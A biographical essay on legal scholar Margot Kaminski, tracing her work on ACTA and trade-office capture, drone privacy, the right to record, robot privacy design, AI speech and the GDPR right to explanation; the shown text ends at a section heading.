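# Margot Kaminski: a professional biography

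## Publishing, Yale Law School and the Information Society Project, to 2014

Margot E. Kaminski is an American legal scholar who studies privacy, free speech and new technologies, including artificial intelligence. She is the Moses Lasky Professor of Law at the University of Colorado, and since 2017 she has directed the Privacy Initiative at Silicon Flatirons, the law school's center for law, technology and entrepreneurship. She worked in book publishing before going into law, and her early articles were mostly about copyright and trade agreements.

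### Publishing and law school

Kaminski graduated from Harvard in 2004 with a degree in American history and literature. She then worked in New York as contract manager and assistant literary agent at the Wylie Agency, which was already writing contracts with electronic books in mind. In Colorado Law's *Professor Margot Kaminski Named Moses Lasky Professor of Law*, she traced her interest in copyright to that work. She said the main reason she applied to law school was a Supreme Court case from that time on authors' rights in digital copies.

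Kaminski put off starting at Yale for a year and moved to San Francisco. Her CV lists a summer internship there in 2006 at Creative Commons, Lawrence Lessig's nonprofit, which writes standard licenses that let authors permit copying in advance. That fall she was an editorial assistant at the literary magazine *Zoetrope: All-Story*.

Kaminski meant to specialize in copyright at Yale, but many of the copyright debates she heard there turned out to be about privacy. The major rights holders wanted telecommunications companies and other intermediaries to monitor web traffic and downloads for pirated files, which required surveillance of what customers sent and received. Many of her friends and colleagues were dealing with national security questions that followed the September 11 attacks, which often involved privacy too.

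She spent the summer of 2008 as a Google Policy Fellow at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online. A team there was litigating over national security surveillance. In Colorado Law's *Privacy in the Digital Age With Margot E. Kaminski*, she said the experience opened her eyes to the importance of human rights in the digital age. Her law school dates her turn to privacy to that summer, but until 2014 most of her publications were still about intellectual property and discussed privacy mainly as something that strict enforcement put at risk.

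Back at Yale for her last year, 2009–10, she was one of the student founders of the Media Freedom and Information Access (MFIA) Clinic. Its students work on real cases under a lawyer's supervision, litigating for government transparency and press freedom, including in cases that involve new technologies. Kaminski has recalled that she and the others asked who should count as a journalist, and how the same technologies could be used both to watch people and to hold the powerful to account.

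Much of the clinic's field rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and the press from government restriction but leaves private companies largely free to set their own rules. The amendment does not give reporters a general right to see government files, so transparency cases often depend on statutes such as the Freedom of Information Act. David Schulz, a First Amendment lawyer, supervised the students from the beginning. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2015), he later became the clinic's full-time codirector, with money from the Stanton and Knight foundations, so that it could take more cases and pursue precedents that protect investigative reporters.

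Kaminski received her J.D. in 2010, then clerked for a year in Fairbanks, Alaska, for Judge Andrew J. Kleinfeld of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

### Running the Information Society Project

In 2011 she returned to Yale as executive director of the Information Society Project (ISP), Yale Law School's research center on law and information technology, where she had been a student fellow. Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law, founded the ISP in 1997 and directs it. The executive director works under him, running projects and doing their own research. For example, the Berkman Klein Center's *Nikolas Guggenberger named executive director Information Society Project* (2019) described the job of a later executive director as overseeing a project on the digital public sphere while continuing to write on platforms, privacy and antitrust. Kaminski held the post until 2014,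 along with the titles of research scholar and lecturer in law.

She taught a seminar, Access to Knowledge, on how intellectual property rules affect who can get books, medicines and information. Nicholas Bramble taught it with her in spring 2012, and Christina Mulligan in the following two semesters. In spring 2014 she and Balkin taught Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Law, the first course on AI in her teaching record. She has said that many questions about AI and robots still felt hypothetical when she was a law student.

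Her articles from the ISP years deal mainly with two subjects: speech and surveillance, and international copyright. On the first, she wrote about when an online call to gather becomes incitement to riot, whether the case law on wearing masks in public can guide courts on anonymous speech online, and the privacy of people when social networks show their friends what they read. In June 2013, in the week that newspapers revealed the US surveillance program PRISM, she explained its legal basis in *The Atlantic*. On copyright, she and Shlomit Yanisky Ravid defended the Marrakesh Treaty for visually impaired people, arguing that a binding treaty was better than soft law, meaning guidance that no state has to follow. Most of her copyright articles, however, grew out of a different treaty.

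### ACTA

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights. The United States, Japan, the European Union and several other governments negotiated it between 2008 and 2010. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the president, gave the official reasons for the treaty in a 2008 fact sheet, *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)*. It said that fake medical supplies, batteries and brake pads endanger the public, and that piracy hurts businesses and gives organized crime an easy source of money.

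Kaminski first wrote about ACTA in a student comment in the *Yale Journal of International Law* in 2009, before any draft was public. She predicted that it would raise protection and criminal penalties while bypassing existing institutions and ignoring the interests of developing countries. A draft leaked in March 2010. She went through it point by point in *The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement* (2010), a post on Balkin's blog, and found almost exactly what she had predicted.

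Part of her objection was to the choice of forum. In *An Overview and the Evolution of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement* (2011), she described ACTA as the latest of several moves between forums by the same countries. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, had handled the subject first. Countries that wanted stronger rights shifted it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 1994 agreement, known as TRIPS, set minimum standards for copyright, patents and trademarks. When they became frustrated with the WTO too, they turned to bilateral deals and then to ACTA, which had its own governing committee. Argentina, Brazil, India and China, which had an interest in more flexible rules, were not invited. The trade office had answered this point briefly in its fact sheet, saying that a separate agreement was an appropriate way for interested countries to proceed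 and that others could join later.

She also objected to what the drafts contained. TRIPS requires criminal penalties for willful copyright infringement on a "commercial scale", which governments understood to mean selling copies. The United States wanted the term to cover "private financial gain". On that reading, a person who downloads a song might be a criminal, because they save its price. TRIPS lets countries choose between fines and prison, while the leaked draft required both to be available. TRIPS also lets customs officers give a rights holder the names of importers after a ruling that the goods infringe. American negotiators wanted to allow this disclosure as soon as officers had seized suspect goods.

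The governments published an official draft that April. It borrowed heavily from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law under which websites avoid liability if they take material down on a copyright owner's notice. In *The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, Part II* (2010), Kaminski pointed out that the draft had no equivalent of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Days later, in *Treaty targets Internet, not knockoff purses* (2010), published in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, she warned that repressive governments could abuse the treaty's system for sharing information about suspects.

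Negotiators dropped the notice-and-takedown rules from the final text, and Kaminski acknowledged in the 2011 paper that the language had become more moderate. She maintained that the wider criminal liability, stricter border measures and new committee were still serious departures from existing law. She also recorded the changes between drafts, because she expected the discarded proposals to return in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a larger trade agreement that the United States was then negotiating with countries around the Pacific.

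### The trade office's replies and the end of ACTA

The trade office denied that it had kept ACTA secret. Its 2008 fact sheet listed press releases and a public request for comments, and USTR's *The Office of U.S. Trade Representative Releases Summary of Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement* (2009) presented a summary of the talks as proof of the Obama administration's commitment to transparency. Ambassador Ron Kirk, the Trade Representative, gave a fuller answer in USTR's *Ask The Ambassador* about the text itself, which these materials did not provide. He wrote that governments customarily keep proposals confidential so that they can speak frankly and compromise, and that the United States could not decide alone what to release.

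That is a reasonable defense of confidentiality early in a negotiation, but it is weaker as an account of this one. *Going It Alone* (Hathaway and Kapczynski, 2011) cited leaked diplomatic cables in which negotiating partners complained to Washington that the talks were more secret than was customary outside security agreements. It also cited a July 2010 Commerce Department email that identified the United States as the only party still opposed to releasing the text.

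A second dispute concerned the administration's plan to conclude ACTA as a "sole executive agreement", which takes effect on the president's authority without a vote in either house of Congress. Kirk (2011) defended the plan in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. He wrote that his staff had held dozens of meetings and calls with congressional staff, and that ACTA required no new legislation because it was fully consistent with US law. He listed earlier trade agreements that had taken effect the same way, including deals on beef and winemaking and several on intellectual property.

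Hathaway and Kapczynski thought consistency with existing law was irrelevant. The Constitution gives Congress power over intellectual property, and a treaty that merely repeats current law makes that law harder to change, since any amendment may violate the treaty. They were also not sure that ACTA was consistent with existing law, because the Congressional Research Service had found that some federal provisions could conflict with it, depending on how broadly it was read. Kirk's letter quoted a computer industry association as seeing no conflict with domestic law, but earlier that year the association had warned against agreements that would stop American courts from developing copyright law further.

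Kaminski took up the constitutional question in a 2012 article on the trade office's "democracy problem". She attributed the problem partly to habit. Under the "fast track" procedure, Congress voted on finished trade agreements without amending them, and after Congress let the procedure expire, the office carried on as though it still had authority or soon would. She wanted the office to involve Congress, accept transparency as the norm and consult public interest groups.

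Negotiating governments signed ACTA in Tokyo in October 2011, but the European Parliament rejected it on July 4, 2012, by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The Parliament had never before used its power under the Lisbon Treaty to turn down a trade agreement. Five of its committees had already given negative opinions, and a petition against the treaty had gathered more than two million signatures, as Jasserand reported in *European Parliament* (2012). ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect and got one, from Japan. Kaminski had wrongly predicted in 2011 that it would be the new international standard for enforcement.

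### The capture argument

By then Kaminski was more interested in the office that had produced the treaty. "Regulatory capture" usually means that a public agency has come to serve the industry it deals with. She had used the phrase loosely in her 2010 posts, for any rule that set customs officers and police to work for private companies. *The Capture of International Intellectual Property Law Through the U.S. Trade Regime* (2014) explains how capture could come about and ties it to particular gaps in American administrative law.

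Her account starts with the advisory committees that see the trade office's draft texts. The committee on intellectual property included the recording and pharmaceutical industries but had no members from internet companies, universities or public interest groups. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most agencies' advisory committees to have balanced membership, short terms and open meetings, but Congress exempted the trade committees from much of it. The law on agency rulemaking does not apply to trade negotiation, and the office withheld documents from Freedom of Information Act requests on national security grounds. Negotiators therefore heard detailed advice on wording from one side only. In *Capture, Sunlight, And The TPP Leak* (2013), written the day after WikiLeaks published the TPP's draft chapter on intellectual property, Kaminski called the office's conference calls for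 people outside the committees "transparency theater". The calls covered everything from dairy to textiles, while the problems lay in the draft text.

The effect on the law came through what Kaminski called "regulatory paraphrasing", in which negotiators tasked with exporting US law restate it in their own words instead of copying the statutes. She found that they turned rules industry disliked into looser standards, wrote court decisions industry liked into treaties as settled law, and left out exceptions that protect the public. Some of these changes matched requests in the advisory committees' published reports.

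*How US trade negotiators are secretly changing intellectual property law*, an article in Quartz, used one of her examples. In *Kirtsaeng v. Wiley* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a student could resell in the United States textbooks lawfully bought in Thailand. An existing trade agreement with Jordan contained the opposite rule, and American negotiators took the same position as that agreement in the TPP talks. Some of the trade office's advisers had filed briefs on the losing side in the case. Kaminski feared that if Congress approved such a term, the threat of trade sanctions could push lawmakers to overturn the Court's decision. The trade office declined to comment on the contradiction.

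When Congress wrote the exemption in 1974, the Senate reasoned that advisers are useful only if they know the country's negotiating strategy, which nobody can discuss in a public meeting. This justifies closed meetings but not a one-sided committee, since a librarian or a search company can keep a secret as well as a record label can. A harder objection is that a treaty among a dozen legal systems can seldom reproduce an American statute word for word, so some paraphrase is unavoidable. Kaminski's case therefore depends on the changes running consistently in one direction, and her best evidence for this is their link to the committee reports.

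Congress could refuse to renew fast track, but she called that a blunt instrument that might kill international trade altogether. She preferred a more modest remedy, in which Congress would again apply the advisory committee law to the trade office. The office advertised for members of a new public interest committee, but its charter kept the exemptions. The American Prospect (2023) agreed that copyright holders had driven what digital trade agenda there was at the time, and said technology companies had since gained a similar hold. If so, the weakness was in the institution more than in any one industry, which fits her diagnosis.

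### "Drone Federalism"

Her best-known privacy essay from the Yale years, *Drone Federalism* (Kaminski, 2013), also concerns who should make the rules. It proposes leaving privacy rules for private drone use to the states. Civilian drones were due to enter the national airspace as early as 2015, and many people thought Congress should regulate both police and private use.

Her main reason was that states already had experience regulating how private people spy on one another, through statutes and common-law torts, which let a victim sue for damages. Her other reason was the First Amendment. A state can limit its own police without raising a free speech problem, because police have no free speech right to conduct surveillance, but stopping a reporter or a protester from filming from the air may well restrict speech. Nobody knew where courts would draw that line for drones, and Kaminski thought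 it safer for several states to try different rules than for Congress to set a single one. The journal's summary of *Drone Federalism* includes the qualification that state law should come first "at least for now".

The states at first did little with the opportunity. In early 2014, Kaminski observed in WNYC Studios' *Drone Law* that most states that had acted, with the support of the American Civil Liberties Union, had restricted the police and not private users. The program described the results as a patchwork that reflected local culture and business interests.

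The usual argument for a single federal rule is that state laws form a patchwork, so an operator who works in several states must follow all of their laws and residents' protection depends on where they live. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Drones and Privacy* noted that Congress's authority over interstate commerce gives it the broadest scope of any branch to set national standards. Platt (2017), in *The Drone Wars*, proposed that the Federal Aviation Administration write one privacy regulation and leave the states to carry it out, so that protection would be uniform and enforcement local. Gruber (2015), in *Commercial Drones and Privacy*, used Kaminski's phrase "drone federalism" in his subtitle, which asked whether we can trust states with it.

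Others accepted much of her position. Brookings' *Civilian Drones, Privacy, and the Federal-State Balance* (2014), an essay by Wells Bennett, treated existing state privacy law as the most compelling reason for the states to lead. It also noted that the White House was preparing voluntary national guidelines. The disagreement is partly about timing. A uniform rule is more useful once lawmakers know what it should contain, and in 2013 they knew little about that. Kaminski's argument is strong for that period but weakens as the states' results come in. She was still working on the question when she left Yale for Ohio State in 2014, and the next year she testified on drones before a House subcommittee.

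## Ohio State, 2014 to 2017: drones, robots and the right to record

Kaminski joined Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law in fall 2014 as an assistant professor, her first tenure-track post, and stayed until spring 2017. She taught privacy law, intellectual property, property and cyberlaw. While there, she became a fellow of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. Her CV lists her on the program committee of We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy, from 2015. From 2016 she co-edited the technology law section of Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review recent scholarship they admire.

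An *Internet Policy Review* profile of Kaminski from these years still lists international intellectual property law among her fields, alongside surveillance, AI and robotics. She wrote in *The New York Times* in April 2015 against secrecy in the TPP talks, and in 2017 she published an article on copyright with Guy Rub, a colleague at Ohio State. Most of her work at Ohio State, however, was about surveillance by private people and companies, and about a problem she had raised in "Drone Federalism", which is that a law against recording people may also restrict speech. For example, a ban on flying cameras over private land that protects a family in its garden may also stop a journalist from photographing a chemical spill on a factory's grounds.

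### What recording does to people

American legislatures had passed many laws against private surveillance without convincingly explaining what harm the laws prevent. Someone who walks down a street has chosen to be seen, so it is not obvious what they lose when a camera records them. In *Regulating Real-World Surveillance* (2015), Kaminski argued that the lack of an explanation made the laws piecemeal and hard to justify to voters, and left judges with a weak case for privacy when they weighed a law against freedom of expression.

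Her answer starts from the social psychologist Irwin Altman, who described privacy as "boundary management". People continually adjust how open they are to others, for example by closing a door, lowering their voices or moving to an emptier part of a park. Kaminski argues that surveillance does harm when it interferes with their ability to do this. A garden fence does not block a drone's view from above, and people who do not know the drone is there cannot adjust to it.

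Kaminski derived two government interests from this. The first is notifying people of a recording device so they can change what they do or say. The second is preventing surveillance altogether where people would otherwise protect themselves in undesirable ways, such as staying out of their gardens or away from political meetings. She found that existing laws fit this division because they either require notice or ban the surveillance. She offered the framework to legislators as a guide for newer devices, including license plate readers and robots.

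The second interest depends on evidence that people change their behavior when they feel watched. She and Shane Witnov had argued in an article that surveillance has a "conforming effect" that harms democracy. Ryan Calo, a scholar of robotics law, published a reply in 2016. It is harder to decide which changes in behavior are undesirable. A shoplifter who notices a camera and leaves has also changed his behavior, and few people would count that as a loss. The theory therefore also requires a judgment about which activities deserve protection, which can't come from psychology.

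### The right to record

Meanwhile, federal appeals courts were recognizing a First Amendment "right to record". Kaminski relied on decisions including *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), which protected filming officials in public spaces, and *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012). These courts limited the right to recording officials or matters of public concern, knowing that a broader right would threaten many privacy laws.

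In *Privacy and the Right to Record* (2017), Kaminski asked how judges should treat those privacy laws now. The draft won the Junior Scholar Award at the 2016 Privacy Law Scholars Conference. She began by arguing that the harm is "situated", meaning that it happens in a particular place, at the moment of recording, because the recorder changes what kind of place it is. For example, a support group changes when a camera is running.

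Kaminski then argued that physical space is "rivalrous," meaning that one person's use of it can spoil another's. First Amendment law has long let governments manage such conflicts. A city may limit the volume of a concert in a park, for instance, as long as it does not restrict which songs are played. Kaminski placed recording laws in that tradition. A legislature that wants to preserve the character of a setting has a different aim from one that wants to suppress information, and its law may even help speech, because people talk more freely when they know nobody is recording them.

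In the last step, Kaminski limited her argument by separating recording from publication. A recording law governs an interaction between people in one place. It does not restrict what an editor can print afterward, so it leaves intact the strong American protection for publishing information. Privacy can therefore justify a limit on recording when the recording would disrupt how others use a particular space and the government is not trying to keep the content from the public. Kaminski added that the privacy interest will not always be enough.

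The opposing view favors the person recording. Marceau and Chen (2016) argued that video recording is speech and that the First Amendment presumptively protects it in public. Simonson (2016) defended a right to film the police up to the point of physical interference. These rules are easier to apply than Kaminski's, because a bystander can tell whether he is blocking an arrest but can hardly tell whether he is changing the character of a sidewalk. An officer who dislikes being filmed could also use a vague standard to justify stopping him.

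A strong presumption does less to protect someone who is recorded while entering a clinic or attending a protest in a mask. In *Recording as Heckling*, Skinner-Thompson (2019) treated a person's reasonable efforts to stay private in public as a form of expression too. On this view, a recording that defeats those efforts resembles a heckler drowning out a speaker, and courts have to weigh one speech interest against another. Skinner-Thompson, Simonson, and Marceau and Chen thanked Kaminski for comments on their drafts.

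The case for a near-absolute right to record is strongest when the subject is a police officer on duty, and in that situation Kaminski agreed with its advocates. In 2016 she wrote a brief for First Amendment professors in *Fields v. Philadelphia*, supporting a right to record law enforcement officials in public places. Richard Fields, a student, had photographed police breaking up a house party, and Amanda Geraci had tried to film an arrest at a demonstration. The trial judge ruled against them because neither had been expressing a message, such as criticism of the police, while recording. The Third Circuit rejected that reasoning in July 2017 and held that the First Amendment protects the recording of police doing their jobs in public. It found the individual officers immune from damages because the right had not been clearly established when they acted, but it sent the claims against the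 city back to the trial court.

Later rulings have tested laws that require notice, the milder of her two kinds. Coleman and Janes (2021), in *A Right to Record the Police*, reported that in December 2020 the First Circuit recognized a right to record the police, even secretly. In 2025 the full Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that generally requires people to tell others before recording a face-to-face conversation. Both rulings fit Kaminski's approach reasonably well, since the public has a strong interest in how officers behave when they think no one is filming, and private conversation depends on knowing who is listening.

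Kaminski also served as an appointed member of the Columbus mayor's committee on police body-worn cameras in 2015 and 2016. Such cameras may document misconduct, but they also film the insides of homes and people in distress. Columbus officers began wearing them around the end of 2016.

### Surveillance by the government

Her other 2016 brief, for First Amendment scholars in *Wikimedia v. NSA*, challenged "Upstream" surveillance, in which the National Security Agency searches communications as they cross the internet's main cables. The newsletter First Amendment News named it the lower court amicus brief of the year.

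The main issue in the case was standing, the rule that a plaintiff must show an actual injury before a court will hear a claim. Injury is difficult to show when surveillance is secret, and a trial judge had dismissed the suit for lack of standing. In May 2017 the Fourth Circuit let Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, proceed, reasoning that its communications were so numerous and widespread that the agency had plausibly intercepted some of them. The court dismissed the other plaintiffs because they could not show the same. Wikimedia lost in 2021, when the Fourth Circuit ruled that the case could not continue without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2023.

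### Drones in Congress and at the Commerce Department

Drones let Kaminski apply her theory to laws that states were then writing. On November 19, 2015, she testified before a House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade. Her *Prepared Statement of Professor Margot E. Kaminski* (2015) described where drones would fly. Of the first 1,000 exemptions that the Federal Aviation Administration granted to commercial operators, more than half were for general aerial photography and 350 were for real estate, compared with 164 for agriculture.

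She counted nine or ten states with privacy laws on private drone use, and the laws varied widely:

| State | Approach as of 2015 |
| --- | --- |
| Texas | Broad ban on drone surveillance of people or private land, with a long list of exceptions |
| Oregon | Lets an occupant sue over a repeat flight after telling the operator to stay away |
| California | Extends its paparazzi law to devices that reach places otherwise accessible only by trespass |
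| Wisconsin | Makes it a crime to observe someone where they reasonably expect privacy, and leaves courts to define such places |

Kaminski expected First Amendment challenges to these laws and thought many would be justified. Texas exempted real estate photography and pipeline inspection but not newsgathering, which she called favoritism among speakers. A federal trial judge struck down the Texas restrictions in 2022 in a suit by press photographers. The Fifth Circuit took a more tolerant view of the law than Kaminski had and reversed that ruling in 2023, finding that the surveillance provisions were a permissible way to protect privacy.

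Kaminski's advice to Congress kept the position of "Drone Federalism" that states should, for now, regulate how private drones gather information. She added that Congress should regulate what companies do with the data afterward, which the state drone laws did not cover. Federal privacy enforcement mostly held companies to their own privacy policies, which does little for a person under a drone's flight path who has no dealings with the operator. She proposed a law based on the Fair Information Practice Principles, long-established standards for collecting and using personal data.

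The industry's witnesses were more worried about delay. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Disrupter Series* (2016), Brian Wynne of the drone makers' association complained that the aviation agency had missed its deadline for commercial rules. John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, warned that legislators tend to overregulate fast-changing technology and should first see what existing law covers. Joshua Walden of Intel opposed prescriptive rules but endorsed the Fair Information Practice Principles, so Kaminski's proposal had some common ground with industry opinion. The disagreement was largely over whether to make the principles compulsory. Congress passed no general privacy law while she was at Ohio State.

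The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was already pursuing the alternative by bringing companies and advocates together to negotiate voluntary privacy standards. Kaminski co-authored comments for its drone talks and presented at a session in September 2015. She told the subcommittee that she supported the effort but that, without a federal privacy law, industry was unlikely to agree to meaningful protections.

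*When the Default Is No Penalty* (2016) explains why, using the idea of a "penalty default" from contract law, a fallback rule that one party dislikes enough to bargain and reveal what it knows to avoid. A government that wants companies to help write good rules needs something similar. But a company that refused to agree in the NTIA's negotiations faced no general privacy statute. Agreeing could be riskier, since the Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for breaking a public promise. The problem was worst for new technologies, which had the least law governing them. Privacy groups had already walked out of the NTIA's facial recognition talks in June 2015, after companies would not accept that people should consent before software identifies them by name in public.

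The drone talks produced an agreement in May 2016. It recommended that operators avoid deliberately recording people where they reasonably expect privacy and limit how long they keep personal data. Amazon, Intel and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported it. This was a better outcome than Kaminski's account would suggest, but the practices were voluntary, and news organizations could follow their own ethics rules instead. If an operator never adopted the practices, the Federal Trade Commission had no promise to enforce.

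### Robots and machine speech

Household robots raise the same problem indoors. They need sensors to navigate, and a guest may not know what those sensors pick up. Kaminski wrote "Averting Robot Eyes" (2017) with the roboticists Cindy Grimm, Matthew Rueben and William Smart to find out how much of this engineers could fix. They identified three kinds of harm. The first comes from the data a robot stores, and the second from its intruding on boundaries, such as by entering a bedroom. The third is social, because people may trust a machine with a face more than they should.

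Their design principles included collecting as little data as possible, limiting its use, and "honest anthropomorphism". The last means that a robot's humanlike features should not mislead people about what it can sense. For example, turning its head away is deceptive if a camera in its chest keeps filming. But a manufacturer may earn more from a robot that collects everything. The essay discussed laws that might encourage better design, while acknowledging that regulating such an early technology has drawbacks.

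In "Siri-ously 2.0" (2017), Kaminski, Toni Massaro and Helen Norton asked whether the First Amendment could cover the output of "strong AI", a then hypothetical machine that really thinks. Massaro and Norton had raised the question in an earlier article, and Kaminski had reviewed work on speech by algorithms for Jotwell in 2014.

The three concluded that it could, because surprisingly little in free speech doctrine requires a human speaker. They made no prediction about technology. Courts often justify protection by the value of speech to listeners, or by the danger of letting government decide what people may hear, and both reasons apply whatever the source. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), which cites the article, gives examples of listeners' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on Americans' right to receive mail from a foreign government, and readers have a protected interest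 in reading Aristotle, although the dead have no constitutional rights.

The main objection is that if a listener's interest is enough, companies could claim constitutional protection for almost anything their software produces and use it to defeat consumer laws. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski accepted that the extension might be dangerous, but blamed existing doctrine for making it so easy. They also thought that considering listeners' interests could justify regulation, because false or manipulative output harms listeners. Advertising law already works this way, since the government may ban misleading commercial claims. The reply is weaker outside advertising, where the Supreme Court has protected even some deliberate lies.

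## Colorado from 2017: the Privacy Initiative and rights against automated decisions

Kaminski moved to the University of Colorado Law School in fall 2017 as an associate professor. She received tenure in 2020 and became a full professor in 2023. At Colorado her main subject shifted from machines that record people, which she had mostly studied at Ohio State, to software that makes decisions about people and the rights they should have when it does.

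### Silicon Flatirons and the Privacy Initiative

She also became director of the Privacy Initiative at Silicon Flatirons. According to the center's *About Us* page, Phil Weiser, who later became Colorado's attorney general, founded it in 1999. The center holds conferences, publishes reports and helps students find internships. Faculty members lead its initiatives on privacy, AI, entrepreneurship, intellectual property, radio spectrum, and telecommunications and platforms.

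Much of the center's support comes from the industries it studies. Silicon Flatirons' *Impact Report 2021–2022* (2022) lists 61 supporters, including Google, Apple, Meta, Verizon, Charter and T-Mobile. The Knight Foundation, the digital rights group Access Now and a number of law firms also gave. The report ranks donors in tiers but gives no amounts or breakdown by initiative. Several of these companies would have to comply with the laws Kaminski proposes, and in her articles from this period she consistently calls for stricter duties on them.

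The initiative works through public events, private roundtables and fellows. In 2021–22 its senior fellow was Scott Skinner-Thompson, by then her colleague at Colorado. Its other fellow was Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Privacy events at the center during her directorship include:

- an online session in September 2020 on sending data abroad, after the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States
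- a session on California privacy law in fall 2021 and a private roundtable in spring 2022
- "Transparency and the Tech Sector" in November 2022
- a talk by Weiser in September 2024, announced in Silicon Flatirons' *Privacy at the State Level* (2024), with Kaminski on the panel that followed
- "The Ethics of AI and Privacy" in April 2025

The public record is sparse, especially for the early years. Silicon Flatirons' *Archive* lists no privacy events between January 2014 and September 2020, which includes her first three years as director, or after April 2025. The list omits Weiser's talk, so other events may also have taken place during these gaps. The annual report doesn't give the subject or participants of the 2022 roundtable.

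Her work for outside organizations is better documented. She joined the program committee of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in 2020. When Colorado Law hosted the conference in 2023, she presented a paper and commented on another about national security and EU data protection. She co-chaired the law track of the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) in 2019–20, then joined its program committee. She also sits on the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns and litigates for privacy.

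### From drones to automated decisions

In 2018 Kaminski spent six months in Europe on a Fulbright-Schuman Innovation Grant, working at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law and the Scuola Sant'Anna in Pisa. She had planned to study how European privacy law applies to drones, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, took effect that May. It contained rules on automated decisions that had no general equivalent in American law. She told Colorado Law that she came away with "a deep set of questions" about regulating autonomous systems and AI, and she spent the next five or six years on comparative work about those questions.

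A refused loan shows how the European rules work. Suppose a woman applies online to borrow €5,000, and within seconds the lender's software turns her down. No employee has looked at her application. Four parts of the GDPR matter to her:

- **Articles 13 and 14** require the lender to tell her, around the time it collects her data, that software will make the decision. It must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
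- **Article 15** entitles her to the same information on request, including after the refusal.
- **Article 22** restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The lender may use them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if she explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.
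- **Recital 71**, in the preamble, adds that she should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers.

### Is there a right to explanation?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to have a particular decision explained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes their grounds: Articles 13 and 14 concern a system's general logic, Article 22 is a right not to be subject to certain decisions, and recitals are not binding. They also pointed out that an earlier draft had included a right to explanation, which legislators left out of the binding text. On their reading, the lender would have to tell the woman that it scores people on, say, income and existing debts, but not why she failed.

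Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 already amount to a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They thought the information people receive must at least let them use their other rights.

Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, also found a right to explanation in the GDPR, but she mainly objected that the debate over it had drawn attention away from the rest of the law. Writing mainly for Americans, she described the law's system for holding the users of algorithms accountable. She read the GDPR's articles together with its recitals and the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body of data protection regulators. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a company that ignores them risks action by the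 authorities that enforce the law.

Kaminski argues that the applicant has a right to contest the refusal and cannot sensibly do so without knowing the reasons for it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) quotes her conclusion that there is "a clear relationship" between rights such as contestation and correction and the kind of transparency the GDPR requires. This argument is stronger than one that relies on the recital alone, because the drafting history counts against reading the deleted words back in, whereas legislators kept the right to contest in the binding text.

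### What the Court of Justice has held

In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU first addressed a way around Article 22. A lender could say that its employee made the decision, while the credit agency could say that it only supplied a score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The Court of Justice of the EU then settled the question about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, and the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The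 city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided Dun & Bradstreet had already complied.

On February 27, 2025, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Its main reason, which was close to Kaminski's, was that people who do not understand a decision cannot effectively contest it. The Court based the right on Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had, and used the recital only as support. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research program, had already noted that the advisory opinion preceding the judgment resembled Selbst and Powles's position.

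To meet the Court's test, the company must explain briefly and clearly which personal data it used and how. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either one. The Court suggested saying how far different data would have changed the result. The woman who was refused the €5,000 loan might learn, for example, that she would have qualified if her monthly debt payments had been €200 lower. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not have a general rule excluding trade secrets from access.

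The ruling is less helpful to someone who suspects the explanation is false. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula and a year of other people's scores, so that the woman could check what it told her. The Court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but without such material an ordinary applicant can't easily check that account and may need a regulator or judge to do so. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, a later judgment, in March 2026, lets a company refuse a request made only to seek compensation for an alleged breach. That should not affect a person who wants to know why a lender rejected her.

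### Individual rights and "Binary Governance"

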